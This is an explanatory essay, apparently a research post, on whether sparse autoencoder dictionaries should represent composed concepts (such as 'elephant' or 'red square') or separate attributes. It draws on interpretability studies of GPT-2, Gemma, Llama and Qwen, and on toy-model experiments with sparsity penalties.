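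The commenter granted that this was a fair point but held on to readability. A person can understand a "red square" latent, and usually can't understand a list of 512 neuron values. I​n the commenter's view, a dictionary that really did express all of a model's concepts readably would be worth having even if it divided them up wrongly. (The commenter doubted that current sparse autoencoders manage this.)

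The reply shows that being able to recover a feature by addition isn't enough to make a dictionary good, since neurons pass that test too. But a composed dictionary could still be better than neurons, and how much it loses depends on what it is used for.

For monitoring, it mostly doesn't matter whether the model treats redness as a separate variable, because an alarm for red objects can go off whenever any of the red latents is active. The alarm will miss red objects for which the dictionary has no latent, which is a reason to train a probe on "red" as well.

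Editing is harder with composed latents. To turn a red square blue, someone must know that the object is a square and replace "red square" with "blue square", whereas with separate latents for colour and shape they can just swap "red" for "blue". Removing the "elephant" latent to change the animal's size also removes its identity and colour.

The argument that whole concepts are easier to read than attributes is weakest for circuit analysis. With a dictionary of whole concepts, a circuit that measures size might have a thousand edges from features such as "elephant" and "parrot". Someone could understand every edge without learning what the circuit measures.

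### A test on a known circuit

It is easier to see how much this matters in a real model by studying a circuit that people already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) that together detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one.

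That work pointed to three attributes of each prompt that the circuit uses: the name to copy, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary directly from these attributes. The vector for "the name to copy is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. They rebuilt every activation as the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each attribute. They call this a supervised dictionary because it uses labels that a sparse autoencoder doesn't get.

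The choice of attributes mattered. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names gives the same information as the original attributes, but a dictionary built on those names approximated the model's behaviour poorly. The activations were close to a sum of three parts under the original description but not under this one, which is a problem for the view that any complete set of concepts will do.

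They also tried a partly composed description, with vectors for combinations such as "the name to copy is Mary and it comes first". This did about as well as separate attributes. In most parts of the circuit the two dictionaries' reconstructions agreed almost completely, with one explaining between 91% and 100% of the variance in the other. The composed vectors turned out to be roughly the sum of the parts:

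Mary-and-first ≈ Mary + ½ first

Each reconstruction contains two composed vectors, one per name, and the two halves add up to one full "first". The larger dictionary therefore mostly reproduced the smaller one in another form. Changing the order of the names is still more awkward with the composed version, because it requires replacing both vectors instead of one.

The attribute dictionary also made the circuit's graph simple. An attention head computes its attention scores by comparing query vectors with key vectors. If both are sums of attribute vectors, each score is a sum over pairs of attributes, and three attributes on each side give nine kinds of pair. In one of the heads that copy the name, Makelov and colleagues found that most interactions were close to zero and that only the three between matching attributes mattered: repeated name, order, and name to copy. Surprisingly, the name-to-copy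 interaction was negative, which suggests that this head suppresses both names and uses their order to tell them apart.

### How sparse autoencoders compared

Makelov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with the supervised dictionary on approximation, control and interpretability. To test approximation, they replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name, then removed the reconstructions and checked whether this preference disappeared. To test control, they edited one attribute and compared the model's next word with its next word when they inserted the activation from a prompt where that attribute actually differed. To test interpretability, they looked for latents whose activity matched a simple description such as "the repeated name is John".

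In the first version of their paper, which had the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that the supervised dictionary clearly outperformed sparse autoencoders. Swapping one supervised vector for another gave the same next word as the real change more than 80% of the time. This is a weak test for the repeated name, because making no change often gave the same word too. With sparse autoencoders trained on the task's prompts, edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to copy, but they required changing more latents. With those trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation.

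The 2025 version reports better results for sparse autoencoders. Newer designs, especially TopK, came close to the supervised dictionary while changing only two latents. This result is limited evidence about ordinary dictionaries, because Makelov and colleagues trained these autoencoders only on prompts from the task and set the number of active latents to three, the number of attributes.

A smaller experiment in the same paper removed the first of these advantages. It used a 33-million-parameter language model and TopK sparse autoencoders, both trained on the same children's stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ended with "really loved both". When Makelov and colleagues edited the animal with supervised vectors, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals 73% of the time, and its accuracy on the sport stayed at about 83%. Editing up to eight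 autoencoder latents didn't produce the full effect.

The measure of control also has to rule out trivial success. Makelov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order would need about 100,000 latents for this task. It could describe each prompt with a single latent and make any edit by swapping that latent for another, but this would replace the whole description without isolating any part of it. They therefore also recorded how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

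Many latents matched simple descriptions, but overall the autoencoders' units were neither the three attributes nor the full combinations. Makelov and colleagues think the units most resembled latents for small, overlapping groups of names. For example, one latent might be active for Mary and Anna and another for Mary and Ruth, with "Mary" represented as the sum of the two. People can still edit the name with a few changes, but no single latent corresponds to it. A graph would show several edges for each name, each of which would also appear for other names.

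The autoencoders also left out information that the circuit uses. In the head described above, removing either the name to copy or the repeated name changes the model's preference by about the same amount. With the best sparsity setting tried, the autoencoders had a reasonably matching latent for 81–85% of the names to copy, but for only 5–10% of the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They suspected that a small difference in length between the two sets of vectors caused it, so they shrank the vectors for the name to copy. As they did so, latents for the repeated names began to appear.

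In the elephant problem, occlusion makes the absence of a "grey" latent poor evidence that the network doesn't use "grey". If the whole-animal part of an activation is larger than the part that represents an attribute, the autoencoder may miss the attribute, and the circuit diagram will then lack an edge that affects the model's behaviour.

The order of the names had the opposite problem. It has only two possible values, but the autoencoders often split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points and on different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict, so it wasn't just overfitting. They also reproduced it in a toy model with only two clusters of activations, where an autoencoder with many randomly chosen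 latents could reach a lower loss than one with a latent for each cluster. Over-splitting affects the circuit in the same way as describing size with animals. The graph looks simple on one prompt, but a general description needs an edge from every one of these latents.

This evidence comes mainly from one task with rigid sentence templates, and the supervised dictionary drew on earlier research into the circuit. Still, in this case, attributes chosen to match the computation gave a much simpler graph than the units that sparse autoencoders found.

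### Grouping latents into larger nodes

Researchers who draw attribution graphs for larger models have no supervised dictionary, so they start with the latents and merge them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues call the merged nodes supernodes. Their main example is a prompt that asks a model to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt gives the initial "N", and the answer is "DAG". Three latents are active on the word "Digital", each for different capitalisation and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one node.

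The addition that the commenter had in mind with "red square" and "red circle" works here. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Digital" group's coefficients, the latents that promote "DA" became less active, as expected from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues group latents differently depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They may group latents that are active in similar contexts, that promote similar words or that have similar edges. One group for a question about Michael Jordan includes latents for other celebrities and a latent that is more active on the word "synergy", because its response to Jordan's name is what matters on that prompt. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the latents' directions or their connections, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

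People often need to merge latents to make a circuit simpler, which suggests that latents are frequently narrower than the variables a circuit uses. The merging is weaker evidence about what those variables are, because the person drawing the graph chooses the groups for one prompt. On a prompt about computers, it would presumably make sense to group the "Digital" latents by meaning and ignore the letter D. Groups that change with the prompt are compatible with Bushnaq's picture, in which different circuits read different directions from the same activation, but they could also just reflect what is convenient for the person explaining the graph.

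Hand grouping is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Fifteen graphs that people had annotated for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged about 34 grouped latents in fewer than seven groups. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then sort the descriptions into groups. Given the 50 most influential latents, it put about 27 of them into seven groups. Given the whole graph, it put about 208 latents into only eight groups.

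The language model was told to create new groups only rarely after the first 50 latents, so the small number of groups is partly a product of the method. It doesn't establish that such a prompt involves seven or eight concepts and that the many latents are fragments of them.

Better evidence comes from prompts with a known intermediate step, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model should first identify Texas and then Austin. The automatic grouping found a node for the intermediate place on 97 of 100 such prompts. Suppressing that node made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely. The right level of detail again depended on the prompt. For the Dallas question, Patel and colleagues wanted Texas to have its own node, but the surrounding southern states could share one.

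Other automatic methods group latents by what they do instead of by a description of the text they respond to. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) classifies latents by how they respond to specially written prompts and merges those with the same role and name, such as "Texas". *ADAG* (2026) summarises each group by averaging the effects of input words on its members and the members' effects on outputs. These methods come closer to grouping latents by the variable a circuit reads, since they can group two latents that have different triggers but the same effects.

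All of these methods can merge latents that are too narrow, but merging can't split a latent that is too broad for the circuit. If an "elephant" latent feeds the size circuit, the graph for an elephant prompt has one node, labeled "elephant", and nothing to merge it with. The graph is accurate, but it doesn't show that the circuit uses size. To find that out, someone would have to compare it with graphs for other animals, or change only the size direction and observe the effect.

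Arithmetic shows separate attributes more clearly, because researchers can test every two-digit sum. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues find latents for the final digits and others for the approximate size of each number. One path through the graph computes the answer's final digit, 5, while others estimate its magnitude, and the paths combine to give 95. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" left the magnitude path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. In this circuit, the last digit and the magnitude act as separate variables, much like colour and shape.

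The same circuit also needs composed units, such as a latent for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network can't go straight from separate digits to a general latent for their sum. The constraint is the same one that Olah described for coloured shapes. A latent for "the sum is 5" that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The network instead computes latents for pairs first and then combines those into latents for the sum, so attributes and combinations both serve as units, at different steps.

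A person can see this division in the graph by plotting each latent's activity over all the sums. Patel and colleagues applied their automatic grouping to arithmetic prompts, but the groups were too coarse to show the division.

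## How does each kind of unit represent a combination such as a tiny elephant?

For an ordinary elephant, a single "elephant" direction and a list of fifty attribute values describe the same activation. A tiny elephant is a harder case because it has nearly all the attributes of an elephant except the size. People discussing Bushnaq's example proposed three ways a network could represent one, and disagreed about whether a network that represents elephants as combinations of attributes has any concept of an elephant.

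### Three codings

Suppose again that each animal has a value of either 0.14 or −0.14 on each of the fifty attributes. An elephant's value for size is 0.14 and a mouse's is −0.14. Let "tiny" be the unit vector opposite to "size", so an elephant's read-off for "tiny" is −0.14.

The simplest coding changes the elephant's size to −0.14 and leaves the other forty-nine values unchanged. The read-off for "elephant" falls from 1 to 0.96, so circuits that look up facts about elephants still work. The read-off for "tiny" is 0.14, the same as a mouse's. A circuit that measures size can use that value, but a circuit that requires a clear yes or no can't, because 0.14 is no larger than typical interference.

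Another coding adds the two directions, so that a = elephant + tiny. Their inner product is −0.14, and each lowers the other's read-off:

elephant·a = 1 − 0.14 = 0.86

tiny·a = −0.14 + 1 = 0.86

Circuits can now treat both as present. This still changes one attribute value, but by far more. The size is now −0.86, about six times as extreme as a mouse's.

When the inner product is positive, the read-offs rise instead. If "rabbit" and "cute" have an inner product of 0.14, then rabbit + cute gives 1.14 for each. A cute rabbit therefore reads as cuter than "cute" alone (1) or "rabbit" alone (0.14). Bushnaq didn't find this strange, and said associations in his own mind seem to work the same way. He accepts that a network can't give a rabbit arbitrary numerical attribute values this way. It can only add a few attributes as roughly yes-or-no features.

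Only a few attributes can be added to an animal before other animals have higher read-offs. Chanind's example of a "tiny furry pink elephant with no trunk" adds four attributes that elephants lack. Each lowers the read-off for "elephant" by about 0.14, which brings it from 1 to about 0.43. If the other animals' attributes are random, about sixty of the thousand animals have all four, and most of those would have a higher read-off than "elephant". Bushnaq answered this kind of complaint by saying that random directions have a similar limit.

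The remaining coding treats the tiny elephant as a new animal with its own direction. Bushnaq suggested calling it an "exampledon" and imagining that exampledons happen to look like tiny elephants. A commenter asked whether the difference lies mainly in what the model does later. For example, if exampledons have bright purple spleens and none of the fifty attributes covers this, a later layer might have to produce "purple" whenever "exampledon" and "spleen" occur together.

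A network doesn't need a new direction to store facts about tiny elephants. As Bushnaq pointed out, a circuit can read the direction elephant + tiny. The result is 1.72 for a tiny elephant and 0.86 for an ordinary elephant or for "tiny" alone, so a threshold of 1.3 picks out the combination. A separate exampledon direction also helps little if exampledons differ from elephants only in having a size of −0.14. Their direction would then have an inner product of 0.96 with "elephant", and most circuits for one would respond to the other. Exampledons would have to differ from elephants in other ways too before a network could easily store separate facts about them.

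### Describing each input as briefly as possible

Riggs generalized from his description of the unusually cute bunny and proposed representing each input with whichever mix of animal and attribute units gives the shortest description. Under this rule, a tiny elephant is "elephant" plus "tiny".

A rough count in bits shows when it is shorter to name an animal and its exceptions than to list its attributes. Picking one entry from a dictionary of 1,000 animals and 50 attributes takes about 10 bits. Listing all fifty attributes takes 50 bits if each has only two possible values. Ignoring the bits needed for the coefficients, an ordinary elephant takes about 10 bits and a tiny one takes about 20. An animal with four exceptions takes about 50, so listing the attributes is about as short at that point and shorter for animals with more exceptions. The attributes would also be the natural choice for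 an animal that isn't among the thousand.

As with the cute bunny, the coefficients for the tiny elephant don't match what circuits read. Both coefficients are 1, while both read-offs are 0.86. Riggs wanted the mix that reflects the model's computation more simply. Measuring that would mean counting the edges into circuits as well as the entries in the sum, and counting the edges requires knowing what the circuits read.

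### Does an elephant need a label?

Chanind objected that only the attributes are real units, partly because an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have identical activations if animals were only sums of attributes. To distinguish them, the network needs a separate label direction for each animal, nearly perpendicular to everything else. Chanind compared the animals to a "red triangle" latent, which a sparse autoencoder can learn in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". On this view, a good dictionary contains the things that can vary freely.

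Bushnaq agreed that his network can't represent an elephant without its attributes. But he counts a direction as a unit if the network's circuits read it, and they read "elephant". He said people could call the attributes the base units, but they would then struggle even to recognise the circuits that look up facts about elephants, as they would if they described the network by its neurons. He also pointed out that "elephant" is nearly perpendicular to each attribute and should be no closer to "pink" than to "parrot", so a circuit can read it by projection.

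Free variation is a hard criterion to apply. Geometrically, any fifty perpendicular directions in the animal space can take any fifty values, including directions that mix size with furriness. "Size" would stand out if it varied separately from the other attributes across inputs, but it can do so only to a limited extent, because the network has learned a thousand animals out of the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations that fifty two-valued attributes allow. In Bushnaq's example, the better reason to treat "size" as a unit is that circuits read it, including circuits about houses and economies.

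Bushnaq's criterion, by contrast, can admit too many units. In chanind's example of training without pink elephants, the elephant label and that label plus some grey would count as two units if different circuits read them, even though both circuits serve to detect elephants.

### Teaching the network about Scrabble

Adam Newgas, who sided with chanind, described a case that tests both criteria. Suppose someone fine-tunes the network (trains it further on new data) to learn which animals' names score highly in Scrabble. The network might add one attribute direction for the Scrabble score. Older circuits would not change. For example, the circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" would still read grey, big, mammal and so on, because the new data contains nothing about animals' fears. Circuits that form during fine-tuning would read the same attributes plus the Scrabble score.

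Two directions could now be called "elephant". Newgas argued that an interpretability tool that had labelled the old one would have trouble describing the new situation. If the network represented something about the elephant beyond all the facts about elephants, the old and new circuits would both refer to it, and so would have something in common.

The two directions would be very similar. If an elephant's Scrabble value is also 0.14, the inner product between the old and new unit vectors is 0.99. The circuits' outputs would differ mainly for synonyms, which name the same animal but have different Scrabble scores. The gap between the directions grows as the network learns more, and after fifty such additions the inner product with the original direction would be 0.71.

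By chanind's criterion, the network had fifty units and now has fifty-one, and the circuits differ by a single edge. This describes the change simply, but each circuit still has at least fifty edges. By Bushnaq's criterion, there was one "elephant" unit and now there are two. This describes each circuit simply, but it doesn't explain why both units should be called "elephant".

Bushnaq called the case a good example of something to watch out for. He agreed that a tool would be bad if it treated the two directions as one feature, and said it should show two circuits that read related but distinct features. He denied that the problem is specific to networks without labels. Fine-tuning might also move a network's arbitrary "elephant" direction, for instance to reduce interference with newly learned features, while an older circuit kept reading the old direction. The difference between the two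 directions has a meaning in Newgas's case and is arbitrary in Bushnaq's, but in an edit to his reply, Bushnaq said he thought this didn't matter as long as the tool is precise enough to distinguish them.

This seems right but incomplete. Labels can drift too, so the Scrabble case doesn't show that Bushnaq's network lacks a concept of an elephant. But drift should be more frequent without labels. A label has to move only when interference makes it worthwhile, whereas a network without labels gets a new version of "elephant" whenever it learns a new attribute of animals that later circuits use.

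### Two objects at once

Olah's factored code loses track of which colour belongs to which shape when two objects appear together. Composed directions have the same problem if "red square" is exactly the sum of "red" and "square", and likewise for the other combinations. Then

red square + blue circle = red + square + blue + circle = red circle + blue square

The two scenes have the same activation, which is the encoder's only input, so no dictionary can recover the pairing, even one with an entry for "red square".

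A composed direction adds information only if part of it lies outside the sum of its parts. Write p(red square) for whatever is left of the "red square" direction after subtracting "red" and "square". The activations for the two scenes then differ by

p(red square) + p(blue circle) − p(red circle) − p(blue square)

and the network can distinguish them only if this isn't zero. Having something left over isn't quite enough, because the terms still cancel if each remainder is itself a colour part plus a shape part.

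The remainders can be small and easy to miss. Suppose the four attribute directions and the remainders are all perpendicular to each other, and the attributes have length 1 and the remainders 0.2. A dictionary with just the four attributes would then capture 98% of the squared length of a two-object scene but lose the pairing completely. So a good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary represents which attributes belong together. Makelov and colleagues' composed vectors for names and their order were roughly the sums of their parts, so any remainders there were probably small too.

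The same problem arises with tiny elephants, because the sum elephant + tiny + whale could represent a tiny elephant with an ordinary whale or an ordinary elephant with a tiny whale. Changing the elephant's size value instead of adding tiny doesn't help, because the two animals' sizes add up to the same total in both cases. The exampledon coding resolves the ambiguity only if exampledons differ from elephants in more than size.

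This difficulty arises mostly with unusual combinations rather than ordinary animals, even when the animals are represented as sums of attributes. Adding an elephant and a mouse gives one total for each of the fifty attributes, and many pairs of imaginary animals would give the same totals. But only a thousand animals are available, and usually only one pair of them fits.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about which features are present from information about which objects are present, and uses probes to measure the latter. It suggests that location often distinguishes objects that otherwise share all their features. But location helps only if the network ties it to the other features, because adding "left" and "right" to the sum above doesn't show whether the red thing is on the left. The paper also allows that something can be an object in one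 analysis and a feature in another, and the elephant is a good example.

### How a network could keep the pairs apart

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey possible mechanisms for combining features. They begin with the example of a duck perched on a capybara, whose feature vectors have the same sum as those of a capybara perched on a duck.

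One solution is to transform the two descriptions by different matrices before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here x describes the first object and y the second. If A and B are random rotations, then A·red and B·red are nearly perpendicular, and a circuit can detect whether the first object is red by projecting r onto A·red. A red square with a blue circle becomes A·red + A·square + B·blue + B·circle, which differs from the result for a red circle with a blue square. The network can therefore distinguish these pairings without a separate direction for each colour-shape pair. Ten colours and ten shapes need 40 directions, 20 for each object, whereas a code with one direction per pair needs 100.

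A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably learn A·red and B·red as separate latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features, since they represent the same concept in different positions. Someone looking at the dictionary might not know how the two "red" latents are related. The two could also affect the model's output differently, so the best latent for detecting redness might not be the best one for changing it. Attention layers resemble this scheme because they also apply matrices to what they move between words, but Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks behave this way.

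Another mechanism multiplies the two descriptions instead of adding them. The outer product xyᵀ is a table of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of y, and multiplying it by y recovers x, up to a constant. For two vectors with 512 entries, the table has 262,144 entries, so practical versions compress it. The outer product gives every pair of features its own direction, as in a composed representation. The network can produce these directions with a general rule, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them one by one. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a sparse autoencoder to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They use the term "dark matter" for information that dictionary methods systematically miss.

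A language model can also avoid putting both objects into one vector, because each word has its own activation. Some evidence suggests that models connect related words with a shared identifier, meaning that a particular matrix maps the activations of both words to nearly the same vector. These identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, and a sparse autoencoder would then find no consistent directions for them. Such an identifier is a kind of label, but it marks one particular elephant in one text, whereas chanind's label marks elephants in general.

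### Changing one attribute in a real model

In language models, the closest thing to making an elephant tiny is changing one attribute of a familiar thing and checking that the others stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this. Its five types of entity include 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, language and continent, and 563 physical objects, with attributes such as colour and size.

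The test for "continent" replaces the part of the activation for "Paris" that supposedly represents the continent with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The cause score is the share of cases where the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share where the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two, so an edit that does nothing gets about 50%, as does one that changes the target as intended but also changes all the other attributes.

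Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Meta's Llama2-7B. On entities held back from training, swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, and swapping selected latents of a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%. The best method scored 60.1% on those entities and 65.6% on new prompts about familiar ones. It uses examples of the desired results to search directly for a subspace that changes one attribute and preserves the rest. The autoencoder did no better than an edit that does nothing, though it learned its latents without such examples and its reconstruction errors also affected the model.

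The best method did well with subspaces of roughly 160 dimensions, about 4% of the activation's total. An attribute with many possible values, such as a city's country, may need far more dimensions than the single direction that represents "size" in Bushnaq's example.

Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. A city's language could be changed without changing its continent, but none of the five supervised methods could properly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These attributes might share directions. Alternatively, the model might derive the language from the country, in which case moving Paris to Japan would change its language even if country and language had separate directions. The separation also depended on the layer. The isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the same model can represent a city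 more as a whole at one layer and more as separable attributes at another.

*HyperDAS* (2025) trains an additional network to find the subspaces. It outperformed the earlier method on the newer Llama3-8B, but still found highly similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. *MIB* (2025) is a broader benchmark that includes the country, continent and language tests. It balances the cases that should change against those that shouldn't, and swapping the whole activation fails completely.

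### What the scores reveal about a dictionary's units

*SAEBench* (2025) adapted the test for comparing sparse autoencoders. Its version trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so a good score can come from a group of latents even if none of them represents the attribute on its own.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the learned directions contribute, using Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74. Autoencoders whose decoder directions were random and fixed throughout training scored 0.57 to 0.62. Those whose directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, scored 0.78.

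Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success at this kind of editing can't distinguish learned units from a large collection of random vectors. The score with fixed directions supports a weaker version of this claim, since it is above the 0.5 for doing nothing but well below the score of a trained dictionary. The 0.78 is more surprising, but the directions that produced it weren't entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length for training to determine, which may be enough to capture a lot of structure.

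Other results suggest that the score depends only loosely on the choice of units. *C²R* (2026) presents a training method that reduces the known faults of splitting, where several latents share one concept, and absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a more general one in some cases. The dictionaries' scores on this test nevertheless stayed about the same. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.657 when trained on 1% of the usual data and 0.641 when trained on all of it. Groups of latents can evidently be used to change one attribute while leaving the others mostly unchanged. That is some evidence that the model's attributes are partly separable, but it doesn't show that attributes are the dictionary's units.

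### Evidence for identity apart from attributes

If models have labels of the kind chanind described, it should be possible to identify an entity without using its attributes. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that entities are almost linearly separable in early layers, so a linear classifier can identify from the activation which one a text mentions. This is compatible with labels but doesn't require them, because Bushnaq's thousand animals are also linearly separable when each is only a sum of attributes.

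*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It looks for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one entity across varied prompts, much like the hypothetical "grandmother cell" in the brain that responds only to one's grandmother. In all seven models, the candidates were mostly in early layers. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where suppressing one cell stopped the model from recalling facts about the matching entity but not about others. For most entities, activating a single cell was enough to recover the right facts, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity.

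The same cells responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, so they seem to track the entity rather than the spelling. They also stayed the same through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This is relevant to Newgas's objection because circuits from before and after further training could refer to the same cell. His case is somewhat different, though, because instruction tuning doesn't teach the model a new attribute of every entity.

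An entity cell could add to the activation a bare label that later layers use to look up facts, or a whole bundle of attributes. These experiments don't distinguish between the two, because activating the cell would bring the facts back in both cases. One way to find out would be to change an entity's attributes in the activation, as in the Paris test, and see whether later circuits still identify the entity. The effects of the cells also varied between model families, so other models may organise knowledge about entities differently from Qwen2.5-7B.

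## Which units does training for sparsity favour?

Suppose each activation represents one object, which is either red or blue and either a square or a circle. The composed and factored dictionaries both have four entries, but the composed one uses one entry to represent each object and the factored one uses two. If both reconstruct the activations exactly, minimising L0 favours the composed dictionary.

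The composed dictionary also wins on the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients that many autoencoders minimise instead. Let "red" and "square" be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the activation contain an amount A of each:

a = A·red + A·square

The factored dictionary needs a coefficient of A on each entry, so its penalty is proportional to 2A. The "red square" entry is the unit vector halfway between "red" and "square". The activation points in exactly that direction and, by Pythagoras, has length √2·A, so one coefficient of √2·A rebuilds it. That is about 29% less than 2A. (The comparison requires every entry to have unit length. Otherwise an autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its coefficients smaller.)

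The gap widens with the number of parts. With m perpendicular parts, each of size A, the coefficients add up to mA for the factored dictionary and √m·A for the composed one. If Bushnaq's elephant has fifty attributes with absolute values of about 0.14, their coefficients add up to about 7.1 in absolute value, while a single "elephant" unit needs a coefficient of 1.

### When the preference reverses

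Composed dictionaries get large when there are many options. With n colours and n shapes, a composed dictionary needs n² entries, while a factored one needs 2n. Composed dictionaries can also lose their advantage in L0 when several parts are active at once. If k colours and k shapes are active and appear in every combination, k² composed entries are active, compared with 2k factored ones.

| Options per factor (n) | Active per factor (k) | Composed width | Factored width | Composed L0 | Factored L0 |
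|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 200 | 25 | 10 |

The two dictionaries have the same L0 at k = 2, and the factored one is sparser from k = 3. But this assumes that every pairing is present. A scene with three objects that share no colours or shapes needs three composed entries but six factored ones.

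The comparison under an L1 penalty doesn't reverse here. Each composed entry splits its coefficient equally between one colour and one shape, contributing 1/√2 of it to each. To supply k colours with an amount A each, the composed coefficients must add up to √2·kA, however many entries are active. The factored coefficients add up to 2kA. So having more parts active can make a factored dictionary better for an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents, such as TopK, but for an L1 autoencoder something else would have to favour it.

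Limited width is one such reason. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 factored entries can describe every object, while 200 composed entries cover only 2% of the pairs. If all pairs were equally common, the composed dictionary would have a large error on nearly every input. In language, though, some combinations are far more common than others, and a dictionary could use its entries for those.

### Common combinations and rare features

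Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that L1 training could produce dictionaries that represent a common combination of features but miss a rare feature. His example has three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in fixed proportions, and feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder might use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3, when we would like one latent per feature.

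Leaving out feature 3 increases the reconstruction error, so the outcome depends on how rare it is. Suppose that all three features have strength 1, that features 1 and 2 occur together with probability q, and that feature 3 occurs with probability r. A latent for the pair saves (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, each time the pair occurs. Dropping feature 3 adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs but saves the λ that its coefficient would have cost. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty also causes, the swap lowers the loss if

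0.59λq > (1 − λ)r

With λ = 0.1, the pair has to be about 15 times as common as feature 3. That ratio isn't extreme for language. For example, the word "the" in a mathematical text is far more common than most specific ideas.

This works only if the latents for features 1 and 2 turn off when both features are present, since activating all three latents would not be sparser. The encoder can turn them off by giving the latent for feature 1 a negative weight on feature 2, and vice versa.

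A wider dictionary gives feature 3 a better chance of getting its own latent, but Till pointed out that the extra latents could instead represent more combinations, such as the same pair of features in different proportions. He thought this might be why Bricken and colleagues found increasingly specific latents in wider dictionaries, such as latents for "the" in particular branches of mathematics. If so, the network might have just one feature for "the" and separate features for the subject of the text.

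As a remedy, he proposed penalising overlap between latents' directions. The directions for "the in mathematical prose" and "the in physics writing" overlap, whereas those for "the", "mathematics" and "physics" could be nearly perpendicular. In a quick test on a one-layer model, a reader of his post found that such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same L0. The penalty therefore seems to do little harm to reconstruction, but the test didn't measure whether the resulting latents were closer to the network's features.

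### Two colours and two shapes in two dimensions

It's hard to check Till's argument on a language model because nobody knows the model's features in advance. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, used data with known features instead. Each input had one of two features from one set, such as colours, and one of two from another, such as shapes. All four pairs were equally likely. In one version of the data, the two features in an input always had the same strength, and in another their strengths varied independently between 0 and 1.

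Anders and colleagues first trained Elhage and colleagues' small ReLU network to compress these four features into two numbers. The network put the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. This works because an object never has both colours. They were still somewhat surprised to see four features in two dimensions, since each was active on half of the inputs.

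Next, they trained sparse autoencoders on the pairs of numbers. They varied the learning rate and the penalty over two orders of magnitude each, with five runs per setting. With equal strengths, the autoencoders mostly learned directions between the axes, which stand for pairs. In the setting they examined most closely, all five runs learned pairs, and only one run learned even one of the original features. Only one setting in the sweep produced a run with mostly separate features, and its penalty may have been too weak to enforce sparsity.

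The version with equal strengths is a poor test, as Anders and colleagues partly acknowledged. Every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, so a "red square" is one thing with one strength, and the data give no reason to split it. When the strengths of "red" and "square" varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly in almost every setting, although Anders and colleagues had expected them to do better at separating the two. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the separate features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning pairs.

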